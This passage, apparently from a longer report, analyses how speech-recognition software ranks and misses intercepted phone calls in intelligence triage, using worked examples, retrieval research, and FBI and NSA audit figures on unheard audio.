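A call may contain several hits, so the software needs a rule for combining their scores. *Integrate Document Ranking Information into Confidence Measure Calculation for Spoken Term Detection* (2015) adds up the confidence scores of all the hits in each recording. Suppose one call has a single hit with a score of 0.9 and another has three hits of 0.4 each. The sums are 0.9 and 1.2, so the second call ranks higher. If the software used only each call's best hit, the scores would be 0.9 and 0.4, and the first call would rank higher. The software could also estimate the chance that at least one hit is genuine. For three independent hits of 0.4, this is 1 − 0.6³, or about 0.78, so the first call would again rank higher.

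If the scores are calibrated, the sum of a word's scores in a call estimates how many times the speakers said it. Ranking calls by this sum suits an agency that considers repetition a sign of importance. But although the ranking is supposed to reflect intelligence value, it also favours long calls, which have more room for hits, and clear lines, which produce higher scores. Two genuine mentions scored 0.4 each on a bad line add up to less than one mention scored 0.9 on a good line.

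With keyword rules, analysts might give "detonator" more weight than "money", or raise a call's score if one of the phone numbers belongs to a target. They can see why a call ranked highly and change a rule that works badly.

Software can also score whole sentences against a search request and combine the results into a score for the recording. *Cross-language Sentence Selection via Data Augmentation and Rationale Training* (2021) does this with recordings from MATERIAL, but uses only the recogniser's best transcript. In the example from Mangu and colleagues, such a method would have scored the transcript "I do inside".

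The final step is to set a cut-off. The system in *Beyond Ranked Lists* (2025) orders items by their probability of relevance, then calculates how many to return, from none to all of them, to get the best expected result on MATERIAL's measure. That calculation depends on reasonably calibrated probabilities. *Cross-language Information Retrieval* (2021), a survey of the field, describes speech search across languages as a possible triage tool that selects recordings for expert speakers. In a listening team, the limit is more likely to be staff time. If the team can hear 150 calls, the cut-off is the score of the 150th call, so a call that would be heard on a quiet day could be missed on a busy one.

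### An invented day with 10,000 calls

In this invented example, 50 of 10,000 calls are relevant. Of those 50, 30 mention a keyword once and 20 mention it three times. The software has a 50 per cent chance of detecting each mention, independently of the others, and raises a false alarm on 4 per cent of the irrelevant calls. An analyst gets every call with at least one hit.

The software finds half of the 30 calls with one mention, or 15. It misses a call with three mentions only if it misses all three, which has a 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent, chance of happening. It therefore finds 87.5 per cent of the 20 calls with three mentions, or 17.5 on average. It also wrongly flags 398 of the 9,950 irrelevant calls, or 4 per cent. A stricter threshold might reduce the chance of detecting each mention to 30 per cent and the false alarm rate to 1 per cent.

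| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Relevant calls flagged** | 32.5 | 22.1 |
| **Irrelevant calls flagged** | 398 | 99.5 |
| **All calls flagged** | about 430 | about 122 |
| **Recall** | 65% | 44% |
| **Precision** | about 7.5% | about 18% |

The looser threshold brings in about ten more relevant calls and about 300 more irrelevant ones. It is worth using if the agency would accept 29 extra false alarms for each additional relevant call. It scores better than the stricter threshold on MATERIAL's measure when β is below about 7.

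Staff time can change which threshold works better. If each call lasts four minutes, hearing all 430 would take almost 29 hours. A team with ten hours could hear 150. If it took them in no particular order, it would hear only about 11 relevant calls. With the stricter threshold, it could hear all 122 flagged calls in about eight hours, including 22 relevant ones. The best arrangement is to keep the looser threshold and put the calls with the highest-scoring hits first. The team would then hear those 122 calls before the weaker ones and reach about 23 relevant calls in ten hours.

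The example assumes that the software detects or misses each mention independently, which is often unrealistic because the same man says the word all three times, with the same accent and on the same line. If the software either detects all three mentions or misses them all, repetition doesn't help. It then finds only ten of the 20 calls with three mentions, so recall falls from 65 to 50 per cent and precision falls to about 6 per cent. With the stricter threshold, recall would be 30 per cent and precision about 13 per cent.

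Real calls probably fall between these extremes. Suppose half the calls are clear, with a 90 per cent chance of detecting each mention, and half are bad, with a 10 per cent chance. The average chance of detection is still 50 per cent, but recall is now about 55 per cent. An agency that tested its software on separate words and assumed that detections were independent would overestimate how many calls it was finding.

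False alarms can also repeat within a call. If a man's nickname sounds like the keyword, the software may report the keyword six times. The number of calls flagged in the example stays the same, because the 4 per cent rate applies to whole calls, but a relevance score that adds up hits could put his call near the top of the queue.

Some software uses repetition to adjust its scores. Wintrode and Khudanpur found in *Can You Repeat That?* that once a term occurs in a recording, it is more likely to occur there again. They used the most confident hit in each recording to adjust the scores of the others. This can raise the score of a doubtful second mention if the software detected the first one clearly, but it doesn't help if the software missed every mention for the same reason.

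### Ranking without a keyword list

Topic classifiers estimate how likely a new call is to concern each subject. Developers train them on calls that people have labelled by subject. Because the classifiers use many words from a call, one missed word matters less than in a keyword search.

*Interactive Spoken Content Retrieval by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a related method, which compares how often words occur in a request and in a recording. For each word, it multiplies the word's share of the request by the logarithm of the ratio of that share to the word's share of the recording. The sum of these products is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the recording matches the request. The relevance score is the negative of this sum, so a better match scores higher.

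Suppose a request gives equal weight to "money" and "border". In one call, each word makes up 2 per cent of the speech, and the score is −3.2. In another, "money" makes up 5 per cent and "border" 0.1 per cent, and the score is −4.3. Together, the two words make up more of the second call, but it ranks lower because "border" is so rare in it. Users can also list unwanted terms, which lower the scores of calls that resemble them.

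Models trained on analysts' past choices, such as the Intelligence Value Estimation described in an August 2006 NSA article, can learn patterns that nobody has written down as a keyword or topic. However, they need a record of which calls people found useful.

Recent systems use language models, which can follow a written description of what someone wants. In *INSPIRE*, Li and Lee (2026) compared several approaches on English speech. The task closest to ranking by content was to find the second half of a conversation among 4,882 recordings, given the first half. The best method based on transcripts, which also used machine descriptions of the sound, put the right recording in its top ten 62 per cent of the time. The best language model that processed the audio directly did so 51.5 per cent of the time, and simple word matching on the transcripts 36.5 per cent.

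The ranking of the methods changed when the task was to find other recordings of the same speaker. The transcript methods placed less than 2 per cent of the right recordings in the top ten, while the best model that compared audio placed 17.5 per cent. An agency that discarded its audio after transcription could no longer compare recordings this way.

Li and Lee also had language models rate recordings one at a time. The model receives an instruction, a query and a candidate recording or its transcript, and must say "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate fits. The software subtracts the model's raw score for "no" from its raw score for "yes" and converts the difference to a rating between 0 and 1. If "yes" leads by 1, the rating is 0.73. This measures relevance to the instruction, not a 73 per cent chance that the call matters. The study tested whether the ratings put recordings in a good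 order but did not test whether they were calibrated.

Rating every recording separately takes a lot of computing, so the models rated only the top 100 from a faster first search. They could not move up a relevant recording that the first search had ranked below 100th.

On the conversation task, letting a model rate the audio raised one ranking's score from 21 to 46 on a 100-point scale that rewards placing right answers near the top. Ratings based on transcripts lowered the best transcript ranking from 43 to 28 or 23, depending on the model. Li and Lee describe transcript ratings as a substantial improvement on this task, but their figures show a fall. The rating models had no more than about 4 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about the largest current models. The conversations were also clean recordings, unlike most intercepts.

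Working directly from audio also avoids the recogniser's errors and the wait for transcription to finish, both of which *DUPAR* (2026) notes as drawbacks of transcript-based search. The paper describes an existing system, SpeechRAG, that matches written queries to stretches of speech without a transcript. But Li and Lee's results suggest that transcripts can still be better for finding what people talked about, at least when the recordings are clear.

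### Learning only from calls that someone heard

A model that learns from analysts' choices can make its own blind spots worse, because analysts can judge only the calls they hear, and those are largely the calls the current ranking puts near the top. No agency figures show how large this effect is, but it follows from how such models learn.

Suppose 20 relevant calls a day concern drug shipments and 20 concern money transfers. The first model ranks 16 of the shipment calls and four of the transfer calls high enough for analysts to hear. If developers label every unheard call irrelevant, the next model trains on 16 relevant transfer calls with the wrong label. It may then rank 18 shipment calls and two transfer calls high enough to be heard. Analysts still hear 20 relevant calls a day, so the queue seems as good as before, but the next round of training has even fewer transfer calls labeled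 relevant.

Leaving unheard calls out of the training data removes the wrong labels, but the model still has few transfer calls to learn from. Training on records of which calls analysts opened causes another problem, because analysts may open a call only for being at the top of the queue. The same feedback loop can develop more slowly in keyword lists if analysts take new search words mainly from calls they have already heard. A language model that follows a written instruction doesn't need records of past choices to start sorting calls, but developers would bring the loop back if they later trained it on what analysts opened.

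An agency can weaken the loop by having analysts listen to a random sample of low-ranked calls and adding their judgements to the training data. This takes a lot of listening. In the invented day with the looser threshold, 17 or 18 of the about 9,570 unflagged calls are relevant, so analysts would have to hear roughly 550 unflagged calls, on average, to find a relevant one.

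## Which relevant calls are missed, and how misses can be counted

In the invented example of a day with 10,000 calls, the software doesn't flag roughly 9,570 of them, and 17 or 18 of those are relevant. On a real day, the missed calls would probably have something in common. Laboratory studies of speech search suggest that the software is most likely to miss a relevant call if its important words occur only once, if the line is bad, or if the speakers use an accent, language or name that the recogniser handles poorly. Counting the missed calls is harder than describing them, because someone has to listen to recordings that the software has rejected.

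### Repetition and short calls

From 1997 to 2000, research groups in TREC, a US series of tests of search technology, searched machine transcripts of radio and television news. In *Perspectives on Information Retrieval and Speech*, Allan reviewed the results and found that search lost less than 10 per cent of its effectiveness even with word error rates of around 40 per cent. The first trial used almost 1,500 stories and measured how well software could put one known story at the top of a list. Recognition errors reduced its success by about 10 per cent. In 1999, with almost 22,000 stories, recognition errors made very little difference.

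Allan gives two reasons why a search can find a recording despite recognition errors. An important word usually recurs, so the recogniser has several chances to get it right. A recording about one subject also contains related words. A story about an earthquake may mention a tremor or an aftershock, and a search that includes those words can find it even if the recogniser gets every "earthquake" wrong. Related words don't help an analyst who searches for a single name.

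Both reasons are weaker when there is little speech to go on. Allan reports experiments in which people spoke their search requests and software used machine transcripts of the requests to search written text. The table shows how far precision among the top results fell below that of searches using the correct words.

| Words in the spoken request | 25% word error rate | 33% word error rate | 50% word error rate |
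|---|---|---|---|
| **50–60** | −11% | −9% | −13% |
| **10–15** | −34% | −41% | −53% |
| **5–8** | −32% | −39% | −57% |
| **2–4** | −38% | −46% | −61% |

The error rates are approximate, and the longest requests came from a separate experiment. Allan concluded that the losses become much worse when requests are shorter than about 30 words. This finding applies to short calls only by analogy, because the recognition errors were in the requests, not in the material being searched. Allan named message-length recordings, such as voicemail, as an open problem. He also thought that a recogniser's word probabilities and rejected alternatives, which had not yet improved searches of news, might be more useful for short passages.

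A four-minute phone call isn't short by this standard. *Extracting Audio Summaries to Support Effective Spoken Document Search* (Spina, Trippas and colleagues, 2016) used 3,012 Australian news podcasts averaging four minutes and 19 seconds. The recogniser, built for American English, had an estimated word error rate of 61 per cent, partly because the stories contained so many names. The researchers chose 45 of the podcasts and wrote a search of about three to seven words for each. Searching the machine transcripts found all but one. That is a good result for such poor transcripts, although the researchers based each search on the podcast's main topic, and a podcast could count as found without being near the top of the list.

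In one example, the opening of a story about a festival in Adelaide, the recogniser turned "Adelaide" into "lake city" and "floats" into "flights", but it got "fringe festival", "vision impaired" and "blind people" right. A search for blind people at a festival would find this passage, but a search for Adelaide would miss it.

Some intercepted calls, like these podcasts, mention the relevant subject only briefly. Two brothers may discuss their mother's health for almost the whole call and mention a border crossing in one sentence. The software has only that sentence to match, so the call is nearly as easy to miss as one that lasts ten seconds. If two men argued about a late shipment for four minutes, the software would probably have plenty of words to match.

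The news results also look better than triage results would because missing a single mention of a word matters less in news. *Search of Spoken Documents Retrieves Well Recognized Transcripts* (Sanderson and Shou, 2007) gives this as part of Allan's explanation: a story that mentions a search word only once is less likely to be relevant, so missing it does little harm. That makes sense for news, but an intelligence analyst may need the one call in which a man names a town, and the man has no reason to repeat the name.

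Recognition errors may cause more misses when the subject is new than when it is familiar. In a 1998 evaluation with about 13,000 news stories, these errors had almost no effect on software that grouped stories by event, and a modest effect on software that followed an event from a few example stories. They did substantially more damage when the software had to detect the first story about a new event. Allan was unsure why, but suspected that the task was already so difficult that errors upset the software's settings. If the same is true of calls, errors will cause an agency to miss more when it is looking for an unknown plot than when it is following a known one.

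### Clear recordings rank higher

Search software tends to rank recordings higher when the recogniser transcribed them well, even though nobody designed it to. Sanderson and Shou examined seven sets of TREC search results, which came from six machine transcripts of about 100 hours of news. In all seven, the top ten results had a lower average word error rate than the top 200. The rates were 20.6 and 23.4 per cent for the most accurate recogniser, and 57.1 and 62.8 per cent for the least accurate. The gap was small, between about three and six percentage points, but it appeared across very different systems.

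To find the cause, the researchers ran thousands of artificial searches of one to 15 words and ranked the recordings by how many of the words they matched. As the searches grew longer, the average error rate in the ten top-ranked recordings fell from 32.4 to 28.1 per cent. A transcript can match many search words only if the recogniser got those words right, which is more likely on a clear recording. An analyst who adds words to a search may therefore find more relevant calls but also push badly transcribed ones further down the ranking.

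The clear recordings in these results may also have had more relevant content. Sanderson and Crestani controlled for this in an earlier experiment, which Sanderson and Shou describe, by putting a hand-made and a machine transcript of each recording into the same collection. The hand-made transcripts ranked higher, mainly because the machine transcripts had lost some repetitions of the search words. In an agency's queue, a conversation on a clear line could likewise outrank the same conversation on a bad one.

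The researchers found a larger gap on SpeechBot, a public search engine for radio programmes. They ran 34 searches on current affairs and compared 311 of the short transcript extracts in the results with the audio. The extracts had an average word error rate of 19 per cent, while SpeechBot's makers estimated the rate for the whole collection at 50 per cent. Part of the gap must come from selection, since SpeechBot showed passages that strongly matched the search. An analyst sees the same kind of selection, so one who judges a recogniser by the transcripts at the top of the queue will think it more accurate than it is on the calls further down.

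Sanderson and Shou also found, in all six transcripts, a few short stories into which the recogniser had inserted large amounts of text that nobody said. If software adjusts its ranking for a recording's length, as many search engines do, this extra text can lower the rank of a short call even when the recogniser got the search word right.

An agency could strengthen the preference for clear recordings if it used audio quality to decide which calls to transcribe first. In *Using Audio Quality to Predict Word Error Rate*, Fish, Hu and Boykin proposed estimating a transcript's quality from the audio before running the recogniser. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, published the paper at a time when an hour of speech typically took an hour to process. With these estimates, users facing a backlog could spend their computing time on the files likely to produce useful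 transcripts.

The proposal concerns the order in which software processes files, not the order in which people hear them. The processing order could still determine the listening order, because a call without a transcript can't produce a keyword hit. If the software never reaches the end of its backlog, the worst recordings can't be flagged. An agency could instead use the same prediction to send some of the calls that the recogniser is likely to garble straight to a linguist.

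### Accents, languages, names and noise

Published accuracy figures can hide large differences between speakers. *The state of speech-to-text*, a 2023 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, shows a commercial recogniser transcribing an interview from about 1961 almost perfectly. The recording was unusually clear, and the speakers used American English. According to an update to the post, speech recognition works much better in some languages and varieties than in others, with English at or near the top.

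The difference can decide whether anyone hears an intercepted call. The best recogniser in the 2009 British test had a 60 per cent word error rate on calls mostly in Northern Irish accents. Recognisers have improved greatly since then, but they still have trouble with speech unlike their training data, as an audiobook-trained one did when Jia and Van hamme tested it on volunteers' recordings. Training on speech closer to the intercepted calls would probably help, but agencies often have little transcribed speech in the languages they most need.

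If an agency applies one confidence threshold to every language and dialect, speakers whom the recogniser handles badly will produce fewer hits above it. The agency will then miss more of their relevant calls, even if they say the same things as everyone else. A single recall figure for the whole queue would hide this, so the agency needs a separate figure for each language and type of line, each from its own sample.

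When speakers switch languages, errors can start before transcription, when software labels the call's language. For example, the software may label a call as French because it begins in French, then send it to a French recogniser. When the speakers change to Arabic, the recogniser may write similar-sounding French words, leave a gap or translate part of what they say, depending on its design. A search for an Arabic name will probably miss the call. Linguists who work only on Arabic may never receive it, because it is labelled French.

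Names are especially easy to miss. The recognisers in the TREC tests had fixed vocabularies, and Sanderson and Shou list sizes from about 50,000 to 65,500 words. Such a recogniser can't write a name that isn't in its vocabulary, however clearly someone says it, so it writes the nearest words that are. Newer recognisers build words from fragments, so they can spell an unfamiliar name, but they may still write a common word that sounds like it. Searching a phonetic index, as the NSA did with RHINEHART, avoids the fixed vocabulary, but bad audio can still hide the name. Missing names is a serious weakness in triage, where a name that nobody has seen before may be the most valuable word in a call.

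Better speech recognition alone doesn't solve coded talk. Even with a perfect transcript, the software will miss a call in which "watermelon" means a bomb, unless someone has listed the code word or something else about the call raises its relevance score.

Recognisers can also drop words when two people talk at once. A reader of the Language Log post ran the same interview through a version of OpenAI's Whisper, and the transcript left out a question that the interviewer had begun while the other man was speaking. The first recogniser had kept it. One clip can't show how often this happens, but a search can't find a word that is missing from the transcript, and the analyst gets no warning that it is missing. Overlapping speech is harder to separate when both sides of a call are merged into one recording, as they were in the British agencies' recordings.

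Calls can be removed because of noise before a person or a recogniser gets to them. *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Program* (Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, 2004) describes how contractors at the FBI's Washington field office removed certain unintelligible recordings from the linguists' workload. In April 2004, they removed almost 30,000 calls totalling more than 1,800 hours. The FBI assumed that a full-time linguist could review 1,000 hours a year, so removing these calls saved nearly two years of one linguist's work.

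The auditors recommended it to other offices, although the FBI's own collection systems could not reliably filter out such audio. The public summary doesn't say how the contractors identified these calls or whether linguists checked a sample of them. The auditors removed part of the description from that summary because the FBI had classified it. If one in 1,000 of the calls was intelligible and relevant, a hypothetical rate that an office can't rule out without checking, the office would have lost about 30 relevant calls that month.

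### Sampling the calls that nobody heard

To estimate how many relevant calls it misses, an agency needs people to listen to a random sample of unflagged calls. Analysts can't choose the calls themselves, because they would probably pick ones that looked promising. Every unflagged call, including those with no transcript, must have a known chance of selection.

On the invented day, an agency might sample 300 of the 9,570 unflagged calls. At four minutes each, these would take 20 hours to hear, which is two days' work for the team that has ten hours of listening time a day. The sample would contain about 0.55 relevant calls on average. The chance that it contains none is about (1 − 300/9,570)^17.5, or 57 per cent, so the check is more likely than not to find no missed calls, even though the software misses more than a third of the relevant ones.

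If a random sample of *n* items contains no relevant ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a sample of 300 calls, the upper limit is 1 per cent, so the software could have missed up to about 96 relevant calls among the 9,570. Since it flagged 32 or 33 relevant calls, its recall could be as low as 25 per cent. A manager could truthfully report that "300 checks found no missed calls" and still know very little about how well the queue was working.

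If one of the 300 sampled calls is relevant, the number of missed calls is still uncertain. The best estimate is 1/300 of 9,570, or about 32, which would put recall at about 50 per cent, but the 95 per cent range runs from one to nearly 180.

Suppose the agency wants to show that it misses no more than ten calls. By the rule of three, it needs a sample of about 2,900 calls with no relevant ones among them, which would take more than 190 hours to hear. This overstates the sample needed, because the rule ignores how much of the pile the agency has already checked. An exact calculation gives about 2,300 calls, or just over 150 hours. But there are actually 17 or 18 missed calls, and a sample that large would contain about four of them on average, which would show the agency that it can't claim to miss no more than ten.

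Sampling becomes more practical when the agency spreads it over time. If analysts hear 30 random unflagged calls a day for 100 days, they spend two hours a day and check 3,000 calls. If the miss rate stays the same, they would expect to find five or six relevant ones. Five finds would give an estimate of 16 missed calls a day, with a 95 per cent range of about five to 37. Recall would then be around 67 per cent, and probably between 47 and 86 per cent. That range is still wide, but managers could conclude from it that the software misses a substantial share of relevant calls. However, the targets, the keyword list or the software may change during the 100 days, and the average for the period would then not match the current miss rate.

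An agency can also sample more heavily where it expects to find misses. Suppose 1,000 of the unflagged calls scored just below the threshold and contain 12 of the missed calls, while the other 8,570 contain five or six. If the agency samples 200 calls from the first group and 100 from the second, the chance of finding no missed calls falls from 57 to about 6 per cent, with the same 20 hours of listening.

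The results need weighting, because each sampled call from the first group represents five calls and each one from the second represents about 86. Finding a single relevant call in the second group would therefore raise the estimate sharply. The agency still needs to sample that group, because it holds the relevant calls in which the recogniser garbled everything of interest. Sampling only near the threshold would miss these calls, which are the software's worst failures.

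All these calculations assume that listeners recognise every relevant call they hear. In the four FBI offices that the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General checked in 2004, 17 of the 151 completed reviews of experienced linguists gave an unsatisfactory rating. This is a reason to have two people judge at least some of the sample, although the reviews don't show how often linguists overlooked a relevant call. If a listener recognises only 80 per cent of the relevant calls, an estimate of 16 missed calls should be 20.

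### Legal review, planted calls and second searches

Lawyers face a similar problem when software sorts documents for a lawsuit. They may read a random sample of the documents that the software set aside and calculate the share that is relevant, which they call elusion. On the invented day, elusion is 17.5 out of 9,570, or 0.18 per cent.

That figure sounds excellent, although recall is only 65 per cent. If the software flagged nothing, recall would be zero, but elusion would still be only 50 out of 10,000, or 0.5 per cent. When relevant items are rare, elusion is always low, so it means little until someone compares the estimated number of misses with the number of relevant items found.

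Lawyers also have some advantages in counting misses. A reviewer can often judge a document faster than a linguist can judge a call, and a collection assembled for one lawsuit may contain a much higher share of relevant material. If 2 per cent of the discarded documents were relevant, a sample of 300 would contain six relevant ones on average. Opposing lawyers may also demand evidence that the search was adequate, whereas the targets of an interception don't know that anyone has searched their calls.

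An agency can use planted test calls to estimate what share of relevant calls its software misses, without having people listen to thousands of irrelevant calls to find the rare misses. It could record 100 calls that meet its own definition of relevance, feed them into the queue and count how many the software flags. If the software flags 65, estimated recall is 65 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 55 to 74 per cent. The agency has to mark the test calls securely so that no one reports an invented plot as real.

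The result depends on how realistic the test calls are. Calls recorded by actors in a quiet room will make the software look better than it is. Testers can plant only the kinds of call they think of, so the test is a poor measure of how often calls involving new code words or unfamiliar groups are missed.

Its main strength is that testers can change one thing at a time. Suppose they send the same 50 conversations over a clear line and a bad one, and the software flags 45 on the clear line and 20 on the bad one. Recall is 90 per cent on the clear line and 40 per cent on the bad one, a difference that the average of 65 per cent would not show. Testers could compare accents, languages and single mentions of a name in the same way.

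A third approach checks whether the software flagged real calls that analysts found another way. After an arrest, for example, an agency might listen to every stored call from the suspect's phone and find 40 relevant ones. If the software had flagged 26 of them when they came in, its recall on those calls was 65 per cent. This works best if the two ways of finding calls are unrelated. A new keyword search of the same transcripts would miss many of the same calls and make recall look too high. Even a search by phone number covers only people the agency already knows about, and the keyword list may work better on their calls than on other people's.

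### What the NSA and the FBI have published about misses

Public documents contain no estimate of recall for an agency's queue of calls. The Texas analyst came closest to one in the NSA's newsletter in 2011, admitting that wrongdoers were overlooked in unscanned traffic and offering language technology as the remedy. That admission does not cover relevant calls that the technology scanned but ranked too low. Scanning more calls would reduce the first kind of miss but could increase the second.

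The FBI audits give figures for unheard hours but not for missed calls. The first two rows of the table come from the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's 2005 follow-up. The third comes from a 2009 audit, as Privacy SOS and Talking Points Memo's *IG Report* summarised it.

| Period | Hours collected | Hours unheard | Share unheard | Unheard counterterrorism hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
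| **October 2001 to December 2003** | 1,676,787 | 478,573 | 29% | 24,786 |
| **October 2001 to March 2005** | 2,589,918 | 707,742 | 27% | 38,514 |
| **2003 to 2008** | about 4.8 million | about 1.2 million | 25% | about 47,000 |

The periods overlap, and the last row also includes some audio from criminal investigations, so the rows don't form a clean trend. One linguist reviewing 1,000 hours a year would have needed more than 700 years to review the unheard audio in the second row. The FBI had 1,338 linguists at the time, many of them part-time.

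Officials ordered much of the FBI's queue of counterterrorism audio by case priority rather than by what speech software found in the calls. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General examined 8,354 hours of unheard audio that remained after FBI offices had removed duplicates, inactive cases and recordings from the wrong sources. None of it came from cases at the highest of the FBI's five priority levels, but 72 per cent came from the second level and 27 per cent from the third, so the backlog was not confined to minor cases. Sorting calls by human judgement instead of software would not guarantee that someone hears every important call.

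The FBI argued that much of the unheard audio didn't matter, because its systems recorded noise and unintelligible speech, and because in many counterintelligence cases it stored audio and translated it only if other information pointed to it. The Department of Justice (2010) told Congress that its policy was to review all counterterrorism audio, and that it expected some lower-priority counterintelligence audio to go unheard. This is a reasonable way to use scarce linguists, but the FBI could not say how much of the backlog fell into these categories. The auditors concluded in 2005 that it could not be sure all the unheard material was safe to ignore.

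The FBI and the Justice Department's inspector general, Fine, disagreed about how much counterterrorism audio was unheard. In *Recent Inspector General Reports Concerning the Federal Bureau of Investigation*, Fine (2010) testified that the FBI had arrived at 4,770 hours, instead of nearly 47,000, by removing duplicates, expired court orders, inactive cases and recordings in English. He accepted some of these deductions but noted that nobody had verified them and that they covered only one collection system. He thought the true figure lay somewhere in between. It is much easier to determine whether someone has played a recording than whether it is relevant, yet the FBI's records left a nearly tenfold range for the amount of unplayed audio.

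Poor records also make sampling difficult. In 2004, the FBI's archived audio carried no label to show whether a linguist had reviewed it, so anyone sampling the archive for unheard calls would also have drawn many that linguists had already heard. As a safeguard, staff could retrieve recordings from the archive after the working systems had deleted them, but the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found that staff would not know to look for them unless an agent noticed that calls were missing from a case. In 2005, six of the eight offices the auditors tested had deleted and archived counterintelligence audio that no linguist had reviewed.

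The FBI introduced one check that resembles a search for misses. From December 2004, its quality control policy required reviewers to examine linguists' translations and a random selection of the material they had marked "Not Pertinent". The auditors had asked for such a check in July 2004. It can catch calls that a linguist heard and wrongly dismissed, but not relevant calls left unopened in the queue. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General could not test whether offices complied, because the first quarterly summary arrived after its fieldwork had ended. Its report gives no rate of wrongly dismissed material.

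There is no known public case in which investigators traced a missed call to a wrong transcript or a low score. The closest example is the Israeli military's software, which reportedly failed to recognise "watermelon" as a code word, but the reports don't identify a call that nobody heard as a result. One Israeli officer attributed targeting mistakes to mistranslations, but these were commission errors, since someone had acted on the wrong text.

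A surprise attack is not evidence that software caused an agency to miss a relevant call. The agency may never have intercepted the attackers' calls, a linguist may have heard and misunderstood them, or analysts may have understood them but failed to persuade their superiors. To show that software was responsible, investigators would need the recording, the software's original transcript and scores, the threshold in use at the time, and a log showing that nobody had played the call.

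## What changes when analysts read a transcript instead of listening

Once software has selected a call, an analyst can read the machine transcript, play the recording or do both. Since 2000, researchers have compared these options by measuring how long people take, how many questions they answer correctly and when they choose to play the audio. Nearly all of this work took place outside intelligence, mostly with clear recordings and volunteers who were not linguists, so it applies to intercepted calls only by analogy. The NSA planned a study with its own linguists in 2005, but no results are known to be public.

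### How much time reading saves

*Two Experiments Comparing Reading with Listening for Human Processing* (Jones, Shen and colleagues, 2005) compared reading transcripts of recorded phone conversations with listening to the audio. One of the researchers worked for the US Department of Defense at Fort Meade, where the NSA has its headquarters. Thirty adults from the Boston area took part in two experiments, each with 18 conversations of about four and a half minutes. They had only the audio for roughly a third of the conversations, only a transcript for another third, and both for the rest.

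In the first experiment, participants answered three multiple-choice questions about each conversation, such as whether a speaker was married, and tried to be as accurate as possible. In the second, they said for every conversation whether either speaker mentioned where they were calling from, or where they lived or had lived.

| | Audio only | Transcript and audio | Transcript only |
|---|---|---|---|
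| **Careful reading, minutes per call** | 2.96 | 2.72 | 2.46 |
| **Careful reading, accuracy** | 90% | 88% | 92% |
| **Scanning for a place, minutes per call** | 3.15 | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| **Scanning for a place, accuracy** | 83% | 87% | 85% |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. Working from a transcript alone was only 1.2 times as fast as listening when people had to read carefully, but 2.9 times as fast when they were scanning for one kind of information. Triage is closer to scanning, and at the scanning speeds someone with ten hours could check about 190 calls by listening or 545 by reading.

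When participants scanned calls with both the transcript and the audio, they took only about two seconds longer per call than with the transcript alone, so they can't have played much of the audio. After the scanning task, 87 per cent said they preferred the transcript alone, and many said they feared missing a place name by ear. An agency could attach the recording to every transcript and still find that its analysts rarely play it.

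The transcripts were made by hand, so the experiments show what a perfect speech recogniser could save. The accuracy figures for scanning are also less impressive than they look, because only six of the 18 conversations mentioned a place and a person who answered "no" every time would have scored 67 per cent. The figures don't separate missed mentions from false ones, so an agency worried about missed calls can't tell how often people overlooked a mention.

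Listeners can also save time by speeding up the audio. In 2004, Vemuri, DeCamp and colleagues, in *Improving Speech Playback Using Time-Compression and Speech Recognition*, played short clips from conference talks to 34 people at various speeds, without raising the pitch. With no transcript, people answered 85 per cent of questions correctly at normal speed and 90 per cent at one and a half times normal speed, but only 61 per cent at double speed. With a machine transcript on screen, they answered 78 per cent correctly at double speed, although the recogniser got about 42 per cent of the words wrong on average. Each of these scores comes from fewer than 30 answers. Faster playback could cancel the small advantage that transcripts gave in careful reading, but probably not the large one in scanning.

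### Errors that readers notice

Two years before the comparison with audio, Jones, Wolf and colleagues tested how well people could read machine transcripts alone (*Measuring the Readability of Automatic Speech-to-Text Transcripts*). Each of 32 participants read 16 passages, ten from phone conversations and six from broadcast news, and answered four multiple-choice questions on each. The researchers left out four people who seemed not to be doing the task. The recogniser's word error rate was 50 per cent on the phone conversations and 20 per cent on the news.

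People found the machine transcripts harder than hand-made ones and took longer to read them. They also answered fewer questions correctly, though this difference was less consistent across passages. They still averaged 87 per cent correct across all versions, perhaps because they could see the questions while reading and could search the text for answers.

The researchers also tried removing filler words and false starts, and adding punctuation. This made the manual transcripts easier to read but seemed to make the machine transcripts slightly harder. In one passage, a man asked what type of exercise his friend did at the gym. The recogniser transcribed this as "what took said can you imagine", and the clean-up added a capital letter and a question mark. A reader can tell that the sentence is wrong but cannot recover the original question from it.

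In *ASR Satisficing* (2000), Stark, Whittaker and Hirschberg let people choose when to switch from reading to listening. Eight users searched broadcast news with transcripts in which 100, 84, 69 or 50 per cent of the words were correct. In one task they picked the most relevant of five stories, which resembles triage, and in the other they summarised a story. The table combines the results of both tasks and puts the transcripts into two groups, the two more accurate levels and the two less accurate ones.

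| | 84–100% of words correct | 50–69% of words correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Time per task** | 335 seconds | 390 seconds |
| **Time spent reading** | 297 seconds | 337 seconds |
| **Audio played** | 37.9 seconds | 52.4 seconds |
| **Tasks in which users gave up on the transcript** | 5 of 32 | 23 of 32 |

Better transcripts saved time only when users were judging relevance. The quality of users' answers did not differ significantly with transcript quality, apparently because people who could see that a transcript was poor relied on it less and listened more.

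But they treated fairly good transcripts much like perfect ones. They gave up on the perfect transcripts in two of 16 tasks and on the 84 per cent transcripts, in which about one word in six was wrong, in three of 16. Stark and colleagues concluded that people are rather poor at telling accurate transcripts from somewhat inaccurate ones.

Analysts may also respond to a garbled transcript differently from the users in this experiment, who had to finish each task and so turned to the audio when they gave up on the text. An analyst with a hundred more calls in the queue can close the file and go on to the next one. A valuable call could go unheard because its transcript was bad.

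### The NSA's OVENCAPTIVE study

*Volunteers Wanted* (2005), a notice in the NSA's internal newsletter, SIDtoday, sought at least 20 voice language analysts for a study that October. The study gave the agency a chance to measure how reading transcripts changes its analysts' work. It was the second user study of OVENCAPTIVE, a speech-to-text project run by the agency's language technology group. Each volunteer would spend about two hours scanning English machine transcripts of foreign-language calls and deciding whether an event had occurred. They could also listen to the audio.

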